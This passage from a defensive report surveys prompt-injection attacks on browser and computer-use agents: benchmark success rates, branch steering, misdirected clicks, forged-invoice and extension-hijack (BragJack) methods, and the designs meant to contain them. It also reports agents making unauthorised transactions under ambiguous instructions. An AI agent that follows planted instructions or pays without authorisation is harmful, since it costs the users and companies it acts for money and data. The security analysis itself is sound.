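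The researchers also ran 50 cases from the beginning, so the agent had to find its own way to the planted text. They chose the cases that had worked best in the main test, so the results reflect strong attacks rather than average ones. Newer models were available by then.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Never reached the planted text | Recognised the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 15 | 0 |
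| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same score for nearly opposite reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got lost or failed partway, while Opus 4.6 reached the attack text every time and then either recognised the attack or carried it out. Between these two models, capability grew faster than resistance, and attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, in the last row, dates from February 2026 and has since been superseded.

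### Images, and attackers who adapt

*VPI-Bench* (2025) tests agents against malicious instructions shown on the screen. Its 306 cases cover five platforms: Amazon, Booking, BBC, Messenger and an email service. The attacker knows nothing about the user or how the agent works. Agents confined to a browser often carried out the planted task without resistance. Agents that could control a whole computer were sometimes more cautious, but attacks on them still succeeded at high rates. Whether the agent saw the instructions early or late in its work made little difference.

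It found that agents often failed to recognise attacks, especially in email. They also sometimes completed only part of a malicious task, which is recorded as a failed attack if only finished attacks count as successes. An agent handling the invoice could still cost the company money if it saved a false bank account for the supplier before stopping.

All three benchmarks use attacks that their designers prepared in advance. A real attacker can watch an attempt fail, then change the wording or move the text to another page. *MUZZLE* (2026) automates that process by searching for attacks, refining them and evaluating the results, whereas earlier frameworks relied on people to choose the page and the injection point. *MUZZLE* found several new attacks, including one that crossed between applications and a phishing attack tailored to agents.

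Such discoveries show that a fixed test can miss attacks that a persistent adversary would find. They don't provide a success rate, because the number of attacks found depends on how long the search runs.

### Results for the models of 2026

The attack success rates that developers report for their own models fell sharply during 2026. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card gives an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios. Anthropic reports that, within its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection, and that this held for coding, computer use and browser use.

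Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the sample is modest. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the developer or its contractors chose the scenarios. Anthropic has also released Opus 5.5 since then, and the result may not hold for that model.

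OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the average share of indirect prompt injection attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's own automated tests. OpenAI built these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so Astra may be better at resisting GPT-Red than attackers that use different methods.

The second figure comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for developers. It tested Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks selected from rounds held in the first months of 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks predate Astra's release, so the test doesn't measure what attackers could achieve by studying Astra.

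OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. Both OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's support that, with failures falling about eighteenfold in the former and about threefold in the latter. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but we would expect a smaller improvement on the outside test if training had focused on OpenAI's own.

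Gray Swan also tested Opus 5. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% is fair only if both models were tested against the same attacks with the same safeguards.

An attack success rate averaged over several kinds of work can also differ widely from the rate for any one of them. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company could not have used the coding result to estimate the risk in the invoice task. Astra's 8.5% rate covers both coding and computer use, so the rate on a webmail page could be higher or lower.

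These tests measure whether an agent follows planted instructions, so none of them quite matches the case of a forged invoice. OpenAI ran another test that comes closer in one respect. It gave models tasks in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely, and OpenAI counted the unintended outcomes.

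Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models also received the standard rules about asking users for approval, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. OpenAI designed the cases to be difficult, so these aren't rates for ordinary office work, but they show that an agent can make unauthorised transactions when its instructions are merely unclear.

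### A small chance, many times over

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. OpenAI's own test of Astra implies a rate of 0.21%. At that rate, the chance is 19% after 100 attempts and 50% after about 330, which is a small number of emails for someone who sends forged invoices in bulk.

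Real attempts aren't independent, and published results for repeated attacks show that the formula's predictions can be far off. The Opus 4.5 figures in this table come from a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the graphical interface without safeguards. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

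| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is close at ten attempts and far too high at 100. The likely reason is that $p$ isn't one number. Some scenarios fall easily and others hardly ever, so later attempts are mostly spent on the hard ones. When $p$ varies between scenarios, with average $\bar{p}$, the average chance of at least one success can't exceed what the formula gives:

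$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^n$$

In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds stays at 1% whether the attacker tries once or 100 times.

This is more reassuring for companies as a group than for any single company. A company whose set-up is among the weak scenarios may lose money on the first attempt, and it can't tell from an average whether it is. Many companies also use the same model, so an attack that works against one will probably work against others. Their losses would then occur around the same time rather than at a steady rate.

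Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Conversely, a vendor that notices the attempts can update its model or safeguards and end the run. For Opus 4.6, safeguards around the model reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Even a test with an adaptive attacker can be hard to interpret if it measures the success rate per attempt. In one test of browser agents, Anthropic gave such an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These are shares of all the attacks the model encountered, roughly 2,200 to 3,200 in total, so the lower rate represents some 30 to 45 successes. Those could have come from repeated successes in one weak environment or from single successes in most of the environments.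 The percentage would be the same in both cases, although the second would be far worse for users.

### Demonstrations and confirmed losses

All the rates so far come from tests. *WASP* and *RedTeamCUA* ran in closed copies of websites, and Liao and colleagues used invented files. Zenity, Guardio and the other security researchers described earlier attacked real products, but they staged the attacks. Fortune (2025) reports that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, researchers similarly manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or in a link on the clipboard.

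A live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for successful attacks, is somewhat closer to real conditions. Anthropic included one in its tests of Opus 4.8. Participants have their own ideas and a reason to persist, but they look for what the programme rewards, which may not be what a fraudster wants.

To confirm that an attack has harmed a user, someone has to identify a victim and a loss, then trace the loss to planted content rather than an ordinary mistake by the agent. None of the tests or staged attacks does this, so they don't measure how many people have lost money or data this way. They also don't measure how many hostile pages and emails an agent encounters in a normal week, which we would need to know to convert a success rate per attack into a yearly risk. For example, if each forged invoice has a 1% chance of success, a company that receives two a month has about a 21% chance of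 paying at least one in a year, while a company that receives two a year has about a 2% chance.

A low number of confirmed cases would also be weak evidence of safety. Because the accounting site can't distinguish the agent's payments from the employee's, a hijacked payment will probably appear in the statistics as ordinary invoice fraud, if it appears at all.

### Will the rate ever reach zero?

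OpenAI said in December 2025, while announcing new protections for Atlas, that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that it may never be possible to eliminate such attacks completely.

Opus 5 scored zero seven months later, which doesn't contradict either statement. Both are about whether some attack will always be possible, and no finite number of failed attacks can rule that out. But the score is evidence against the more pessimistic view that developers can make little progress by training models and adding safeguards. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the success rates that Anthropic and Gray Swan measured fell from alarming levels to levels so low that finding a successful attack took many attempts.

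A low attack success rate is less reassuring when the attacker chooses the target. Accidents are spread across all the payments a company makes, so a fault in one payment in 500 would mostly affect small ones, but someone who has found a working attack will use it on the largest invoice they can imitate.

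## Which defences limit the damage by design, and what do they cost?

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and attack success rates fell in 2026, which suggests that this works well. Training makes a working attack harder to find, but it doesn't limit the damage once an attacker has one, because the agent still holds the employee's session and can still make the payment.

The alternative is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit what those attacks can change. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes the extreme case, in which an attacker fully controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text. A design that is safe under this assumption stays safe however persuasive the text is, but it can still fail if something else it relies on is wrong, such as the division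 of the page into trusted and untrusted parts.

Most of these designs use two models, a pattern that Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans and acts but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and answers questions about it, but has no tools. The pattern suits agents that call named functions, because a function for sending email always sends email. A computer-use agent must look at the screen to determine what a click will do, and the screen mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers.

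### A plan written before the agent looks

In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL, a two-model design for function-calling agents, to computer use. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before any model has looked at the screen. At each stage, the program has the quarantined model describe the screen, checks a prediction, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and follows one of several prepared branches. Text on the page can affect which branch runs but can't add a new one.

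The programs are long because the planner has to account for screens it can't see. They averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on a benchmark of named functions. About half of each program was fallback paths that a given run never used.

In the paper's headline result, the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. This figure represents 62 of 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it falls to 28.4%. Five attempts may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for paying an invoice. The 109 tasks appear to be those that the undefended agent had solved, since adding the 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as successes by default gives exactly the 37.7% reported for that agent. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units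 of text that models process) as the undefended agent.

The main surviving attack is one that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which false visual cues make the program take a branch that suits the attacker. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Many plans include a step for dismissing such notices, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the task. The agent follows its plan exactly, clicks the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's site.

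The researchers tried two checks against branch steering. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM stopped the attack in static advertisements but not in interactive ones, where the attacker could also change the DOM. When other models were asked to confirm the result, they either missed fake notices or rejected too many legitimate ones, and a subtly altered image also got past this check.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found a related weakness in visual grounding. They asked the CaMeL agent to upvote a forum post and planted content that led the quarantined model to return the coordinates of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in 4 of 5 runs without changing the program or the branch it followed.

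A fixed plan doesn't protect the invoice task either. If the plan is to read the account number from the email and type it into the payment form, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still pay an attacker whose account number is in the email. The original CaMeL adds rules about where data may go, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a rule about clicking is of little use unless the system knows what is under the pointer.

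### Covering the untrusted parts of the page

Untrusted content masking, which Nikolić and colleagues published in July 2026, lets the agent see the page but covers reviews, messages, advertisements and similar content with labelled placeholders. The agent can then plan one step at a time, as usual. To learn about a covered element, it questions a quarantined model and chooses the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one item from a list. It can ask at most five questions about each element, and a list can have at most ten items. An instruction to visit a website doesn't fit any of these types, so it can't reach the agent.

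The evaluation used ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, half of which needed information from covered elements. Agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, but the median cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look at.

On a copy of GitLab, some tasks required names or other free text that the agent couldn't obtain through typed answers. Letting the quarantined model return text if a user approved it restored full performance. The researchers also strengthened the attacks from the *WASP* benchmark and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a written warning, and 0% with masking.

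The attacker can still cause a false answer of the correct type. Suppose the agent looks for a particular project by asking about each covered name in turn. An attacker who owns a similar project could make the quarantined model answer "yes" for the wrong one, and the agent would make its changes there. An all-digit account number would pass as a whole number whether it came from the supplier or a thief.

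### Uncovering only what a rule permits

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, October 2026) presents SA-CUA, which hides the content of every page and application by default and uncovers only elements that match a rule for that page or program. A missing rule therefore hides something useful instead of exposing something dangerous. The rules apply to the accessibility tree, so the design also works for desktop programs. A model proposes the rules from a version of the tree with its text removed, and a later check can remove rules but not add them.

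The quarantined model in SA-CUA also gives typed answers, but they are sealed, so the privileged model can't read them at first. It can pass a sealed answer to the user, but it has to endorse the answer before reading it or using it in an important action. Endorsing means checking the answer against an independent source, such as the user's instruction, a contact book or an approved website. A component that hasn't seen the answer uses the source to work out the expected value, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker can make this comparison fail, but can't use persuasive text to make the code accept a false value.

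Seip and colleagues tested attacks in which the planted value had the same type as the correct one, including an attack that used an email from an address resembling a colleague's. These results are for agents using the Qwen3.8-27B model. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Test | Result | Undefended | CaMeL | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 tasks with planted instructions | Attack succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
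| | Task completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks with false values | Attack succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Task completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 OSWorld tasks, no attack | Task completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 tasks from the masking study, no attack | Task completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA did well on the attack tasks, but its designers had built the endorsement routes with a set of such tasks in mind. On the last two rows, where many tasks required acting on unverifiable information, it completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. With another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times as many after caching repeated text. It also does not guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private data in a public post.

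The same paper offers some evidence that training helps. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude models without SA-CUA but with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. This is a small sample, since a model that fell for a quarter of such attacks would still resist ten in a row about 6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to an address resembling a colleague's, the same kind of mistake that the forged invoice depends on.

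### Protecting both the decision and the click

Secure-CUA, also from October 2026, covers untrusted content but treats deciding what to do and carrying it out as separate problems. Choudhary and colleagues describe each step of an agent $A$ with two functions. The first produces a semantic action, $a_t$, which names an operation, describes its target in words and supplies any data it needs:

$$a_t = \text{Generate}_A(U, H_t, o_t)$$

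Here $U$ is the user's instruction, $H_t$ is the history kept from earlier steps, and $o_t$ is the current observation. The second function, grounding, turns that action into the commands $\ell_t$, such as a click at certain coordinates followed by keystrokes:

$$\ell_t = \text{Ground}_A(a_t, o_t)$$

In the paper's example, Bob runs an online shop and asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page shows the review, an advertisement, and a form with Title and Description fields. A sentence in the review could persuade the agent to choose the Title field instead. Or the agent could choose Description, but a misleading advertisement could cause it to click inside Title. Both attacks put the review in the Title field, but the first changes $a_t$ and the second changes only $\ell_t$.

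Choudhary and colleagues divide the observation into a trusted part, $o_t^{\mathsf T}$, and an untrusted part, $o_t^{\mathsf U}$. The form's labels and controls are trusted, while the review and the advertisement are untrusted. The first security condition, generation integrity, is

$$\text{Generate}_A\big(U, H_t, (o_t^{\mathsf T}, o_t^{\mathsf U})\big) = f_t^{\text{act}}\big(o_t^{\mathsf T},\ f_t^{\text{end}}(o_t^{\mathsf U})\big)$$

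The left side is the agent's decision. On the right, the endorsement function $f_t^{\text{end}}$ extracts only the values that the agent has agreed in advance to accept from the untrusted part. For Bob's task, it returns the text of the review, $v$. The function $f_t^{\text{act}}$ determines how the agent may use that value:

$$f_t^{\text{act}}(o_t^{\mathsf T}, v) = \text{Type}(\text{"Description Field"}, v)$$

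The agent fixes both functions from trusted information before it obtains $v$, so the review can supply the words the agent types but can't change the operation or the field. Generation integrity requires that, whenever the agent produces an action, the equation holds for every review or advertisement an attacker could write.

The second condition, grounding integrity, concerns the click:

$$\text{Target}_{\mathcal E}\big[\text{Ground}_A(a_t, (o_t^{\mathsf T}, o_t^{\mathsf U}))\big] = \text{Target}_{\mathcal E}\big[\text{Ground}_A(a_t, o_t^{\mathsf T})\big] = d_t$$

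$\mathcal E$ is the application, and $\text{Target}_{\mathcal E}$ is the object in it that the commands actually affect. $d_t$ is the object that the semantic action describes, in this case the Description field. The first equality means the untrusted content does not change which object the commands affect, and the second means that object is the correct one.

Secure-CUA tries to meet both conditions through a cycle that it repeats for every action:

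1. Software around the models covers the untrusted regions of the page.
2. A model reads the covered page and writes a short program for the next action only. The program fixes the questions about covered content, the type of each answer, and how it will use the answers.
3. An isolated model reads the review and answers the questions. The program can calculate with numbers, choices and yes-or-no answers, but it receives free text only as a sealed reference.
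4. The program produces one semantic action.
5. A grounding model finds the Description field on the covered page.
6. The software inserts the review's text and carries out the click and keystrokes.

The inserted text stays covered in later observations, so an instruction in the review can't reach the planning model through Bob's form. Because the agent writes a new program for each action, it can also adapt to unexpected pages, while CaMeL's single plan can adapt only where the planner has prepared a branch.

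### What Secure-CUA's results measure

Choudhary and colleagues ran three agents on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of copied websites, using Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure-CUA ran five times per task with each model, for a total of 6,000 runs. It completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for the undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL.

The difference averaged 1.57 percentage points but varied widely. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the undefended agent on all four websites, by as much as 20.4 points. With Opus 5, it did up to 13.4 points worse. The researchers suggest that dividing the work among several models may help on crowded pages. Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long, averaging roughly seven minutes per task.

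The agent asked for free text in about 48% of its questions. Masking allows the agent to receive such text only with the user's approval. Secure-CUA can copy the text without showing it to the planning model, which helps with a task like Bob's.

These runs contained no attacks, so they do not directly measure security. The security claim rests on a step-by-step proof. If an action meets both conditions, and the software executes only the resulting commands and keeps the history clean, the next action starts from a sound state. The same argument then applies to each later action. The proof covers attackers who adapt, because the conditions must hold for any untrusted content.

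The proof also assumes that the site's developer is honest, that all attacker-controlled content is labelled untrusted, and that nobody has tampered with or bypassed the software. Covering the advertisement can prevent it from influencing the click, but can't guarantee that the grounding model finds the right field. The software checks that a target is suitable for typing, but the Title field would pass that check too. Both conditions refer to a single observation, so checks are still needed just before a click in case the page has changed while the models were working.

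Even if all the assumptions hold, the defence does not stop the forged invoice. The agent might decide in advance to take the account number from the email and type it into the payment form. The attacker then supplies $v$, the agent types it into the correct field, and both equations are satisfied. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits how the agent uses an answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

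### Limiting which sites, requests and buttons the agent can use

A defence can also limit what the agent is allowed to do without controlling how it decides. Google announced two such limits for Chrome in December 2025. One is a separate Gemini model that reviews each action the agent proposes. According to 9to5Google, it receives only metadata about the action, not the page's content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the model vetoes it and the agent has to plan again. After repeated failures, control returns to the user.

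Chrome's other limit, called Agent Origin Sets, restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that each task has one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also act. For the invoice task, webmail could be on the first list and the accounting site on the second. The agent could then read the email but not forward the mailbox to a stranger. It could still enter the forged account number, and the reviewing model would probably approve because the employee asked for a payment.

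Google calls this a layered defence meant to make attacks "difficult and costly", which falls short of a guarantee. It is also unclear what the limits cover. Nikolić and colleagues describe the design as hiding frames that come from origins unrelated to the task, but Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another origin in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a few weeks after the announcement. Chrome may have classified the frame as relevant, or the feature they tested may not have used the limit.

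ceLLMate, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies its rules to the web requests that leave the browser. This is a useful place to check because a request shows more of an action's effect than a click does. A payment hidden beneath a harmless-looking button still sends a payment request, which a suitable rule could block. Foerster and colleagues consider the approach a natural fit for browsers but hard to extend to desktop programs, where a click may produce no web request at all. A request to pay a forged invoice also has the same form as a request to pay a genuine one, so a rule would have to examine the payee.

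*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) works on individual page elements. To assess a button, it gives a model the user's task and the chain of elements leading from the top of the page's structure down to that button, but not the rest of the page. The model judges whether the task requires the button. A comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the judgement because it isn't in the model's input.

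A second process works down the chain, labelling each layer before revealing the next. If it finds a heading such as "Reviews", it restricts everything underneath, and no element can have more permission than the one above it. The agent receives the stricter result of the two processes. Ordinary code then removes what the task doesn't need and blocks clicks on elements that the agent may only read.

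The remaining weak point is attacker-written text with a button below it and no warning sign above it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases in 5,664 pages. Of 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1,086 had something clickable or editable below that content, and 94 of these had no warning sign above it. Excluding ordinary links left 15 cases. Language models labelled the pages, so these counts depend on the same kind of judgement that Prismata uses.

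In tests with GPT-5.4 mini, Prismata reduced the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, task completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Prismata works only on text, and it doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions. The invoice task needs both the email and the payment form, so the agent could still read the false number and enter it.

### Can anything label a page correctly?

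Masking, SA-CUA, Secure-CUA and Prismata all need a way to separate trusted content from untrusted content. For masking, Nikolić and colleagues mainly rely on site owners, who know which parts of their pages show other people's text. The researchers labelled Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. Few owners have a reason to write such rules yet, so the researchers also had a model infer them from the page's structure, with the text removed. The inferred rules missed 5.8% of element groups on Booking.com, 8.5% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

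The same method did far worse when Seip and colleagues applied it to 115 captured web pages, leaving 36.7% or 44.1% of untrusted free-text items visible, depending on the model. The studies counted different things and defined "untrusted" differently. Seip and colleagues treat as untrusted anything that someone other than the site's operator could change, and they were promoting a rival system. But the size of the gap suggests that a labelling method can look reliable under one definition and fail badly under another.

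SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible in the same test, or in 45 further captures of desktop programs. In doing so, it also covered 56.3% or 76.9% of the trusted items on the web pages, compared with about 5% for masking, so it may hide much of what an agent needs. SA-CUA leaves prices, dates and other short values visible when they match certain patterns, because they can't contain an instruction, but these values can still be false.

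A single missed label can let an attack through, because once the agent reads the attacker's text, only the model's own resistance can stop the attack. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked one attacker-controlled element as trusted, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 17% without a defence and 8% with a written warning. The margin of error is wide.

Browsers can't simply provide the missing labels. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that, across 1,270 real web pages, standard browser attribution assigns 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. This happens because a script from an advertising company can write directly into the main page, and the browser then treats the result as the site's own content. Chrome's origin lists have the same problem because such content has an approved origin.

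Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each page element. It also has the model consider one element at a time, so text in one element can't cause an action on another. Attacks got past its planner in 12.8% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got past INTACT's planner could only trigger a request for the user's consent.

INTACT might not recognise a forged email as untrusted. Iqbal assumes an honest site and trusts whatever the site's own scripts deliver, and a webmail site's own scripts usually display its messages. The record would correctly show that the webmail site put the text on the page, but not that a stranger wrote it. The email would count as untrusted under SA-CUA's definition, because the sender controls what it says.

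Labels for a site's own data can also become outdated. If an attacker got a false bank account into the supplier list last month, the accounting site would now display it as part of its own records. A rule that treats the list as trusted would accept the false account, and so would an endorsement check that used the list.

### Comparing what each design asks the company to trust

The designs fail in different ways, so a single reported success rate isn't enough to rank them. The costs in this table also come from different tests and models.

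| Defence | What has to be right | Attack that remains | Reported cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | The model's judgement | Any wording that still persuades it | No restriction on what a fooled model can do |
| CaMeL for computer use | The plan and the program that runs it | Branch steering, misdirected clicks and false values | 1.88 times the tokens; 28.4% of 109 tasks completed in one attempt |
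| Untrusted content masking | The labels | False answers of the right type | 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost; free text needs approval |
| SA-CUA | The uncovering rules and the sources used for checking | Disclosure of private data, or false data in a trusted source | 4.2 to 7.5 times the tokens; 33% to 48% fewer ordinary tasks completed |
| Secure-CUA | The labels, the surrounding software and accurate grounding | False values in permitted places | About 3 times the time; 1.57 points lower task success |
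| Chrome's limits | The origin lists and the reviewing model | Harm on an approved site that appears to fit the task | Extra planning after a veto |
| ceLLMate | The rules for web requests | Harm through a permitted request | Hard to apply to desktop programs |
| Prismata | Labels inferred from page structure | Harm within the task's own permissions | 3.3 points lower task success; text only |

The developers of Secure-CUA and SA-CUA reported CaMeL's low scores in comparisons with their own systems. Foerster and colleagues had put considerable effort into adapting their planner's instructions to OSWorld, and a version adapted to WebArena might score higher. But the low scores in both studies are consistent with the design's weakness, which is that it has to predict every screen in advance.

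A company can combine these designs. Secure-CUA could control how an email affects each action, while ceLLMate limits the requests that leave the browser. Scoped credentials would limit the loss if both failed, and SOPGuard would add a prompt before text moves between sites.

SA-CUA's endorsement step comes closest to stopping the forged payment while allowing a real one. It could compare the account number in the email with the one the company already holds for the supplier, provided an attacker can't change that record. The other designs could add the same comparison as a rule outside the model. If the supplier really has changed banks, the comparison will fail for the genuine invoice too, and someone will have to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

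## How is a threat model written for one deployment?

Checking an account number against the supplier list helps only if the attacker can't change the list. That depends on who can edit it at one particular company, so no vendor or research paper can settle the matter in advance. The company has to write a threat model for its own deployment, covering one task, the accounts it uses and the machine it runs on. The work takes six steps:

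1. Name the task and the assets it puts at risk.
2. Draw how data and authority reach the agent and leave it.
3. List everyone who can write to each input.
4. Mark where data or authority crosses a trust boundary.
5. Choose a control for each crossing.
6. State what could still go wrong, and who accepts that risk.

For the first step, "pay invoices from suppliers we already use" is better than "help with the accounts", because the narrower task needs fewer permissions. The assets include the company's money, the accuracy of the accounts, the mailbox, every service that sends password resets to that mailbox, and any files on the employee's laptop that the agent can reach.

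The drawing needs one kind of arrow for data and another for authority. The email gives the agent data but no authority, while the signed-in accounting session authorizes it to make payments without determining who is paid. The agent combines the two, so it can become a confused deputy.

The third step takes the most work, because people tend to list who normally writes to an input and forget who else could.

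| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee, and any browser extension that can edit the page where the employee types |
| The invoice email | Anyone who knows the address |
| The webmail and accounting pages | The sites' operators, companies whose scripts they load, and browser extensions |
| The supplier list | Staff with access, and the agent if its account can edit payees |
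| The agent's memory | The agent, after reading any of the other inputs |

The supplier list is the easiest of these to protect. Removing the agent's permission to edit payees costs little, since suppliers rarely change banks.

The fourth step can use the taxonomy's five boundaries. For the fifth, a useful rule is to put each control somewhere the attacker can't write. A warning in the model's prompt is in the same context as the email, so the email's text may undermine it. The email can't alter a confirmation window in the browser, but a malicious extension can. Neither can alter a rule on the accounting site's own server.

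The last step should name an amount or an event. "Low risk" is too vague for a finance director to act on, but they can accept or refuse a risk described as "a false entry in the supplier list could cost us $2,000 a day".

The National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection may never go away, which is a reason to record the remaining risk in the threat model. The warning concerns what a model reads, so a list of threats based on it alone would leave out attacks on the graphical interface, such as the hidden payment button.

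### Attackers who control more than an email

The content attacker can write to only a few inputs. Other attackers can write to more, and each of these attackers makes another assumption unsafe.

| Attacker | New reach compared with the row above | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a site the agent visits | A whole page, including its scripts and timing | The page stays as it was when the agent looked |
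| Embedded advertiser | Pages on honest sites | An approved address shows only its owner's content |
| Malicious browser extension | Many or all pages in the browser, and sometimes the agent's command channel | Commands come from the user or the vendor |
| Network attacker | Traffic to and from a browser with no malicious extension | The page that arrives is the page the site sent |
| Supplier of an agent add-on | The agent's own tools and instructions | The software around the model is sound |
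| The user | The request, the approvals and the settings | The person who approves a payment is entitled to |

The order only roughly follows capability. For example, an advertiser controls less of a page than the page's owner does, but can place content on other people's sites.

The agent might reach a hostile site by following a link in the invoice email. The site's owner can time changes to the page and, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed, use a successful injection to act on other sites. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes a Zenity demonstration at Black Hat in which a malicious site moved rapidly through a series of addresses, filling the browser's history with pages the user had never chosen to visit. Every product Zenity tested was susceptible. An agent that used this history to find a supplier's usual payment page could pick the wrong one.

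The site's owner may also be able to attack the browser itself. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Planted text could send the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw, and the attacker would then control the browser as well as the agent.

An approved-sites list does little against advertisers, because their material arrives through approved sites. An ad blocker would remove much of that material, but the blocker is an extension with permission to change web pages, which is part of what an attacker needs for BragJack.

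### BragJack and the agent's command channel

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security demonstrated an attack called BragJack on five AI browser assistants. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the design these assistants share. One part runs on the vendor's servers and selects the actions. Another part runs inside the browser, where it has access to the screen or can take actions, and accepts commands only from a web page that the vendor controls.

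A browser extension shouldn't be able to send commands to that second part. But extensions can change web pages, and Forever Security's extension also had a common permission to alter the browser's network traffic. Together, these two abilities let it run its own code in the trusted page and send commands as if they came from the vendor.

| Product | Attacker could control the agent | Attacker could read local files | Severity in the public vulnerability record |
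|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini Live | No | Yes | 8.8 out of 10 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No record |
| Edge with Copilot | Yes | No | 4.2 out of 10 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No record |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No record |

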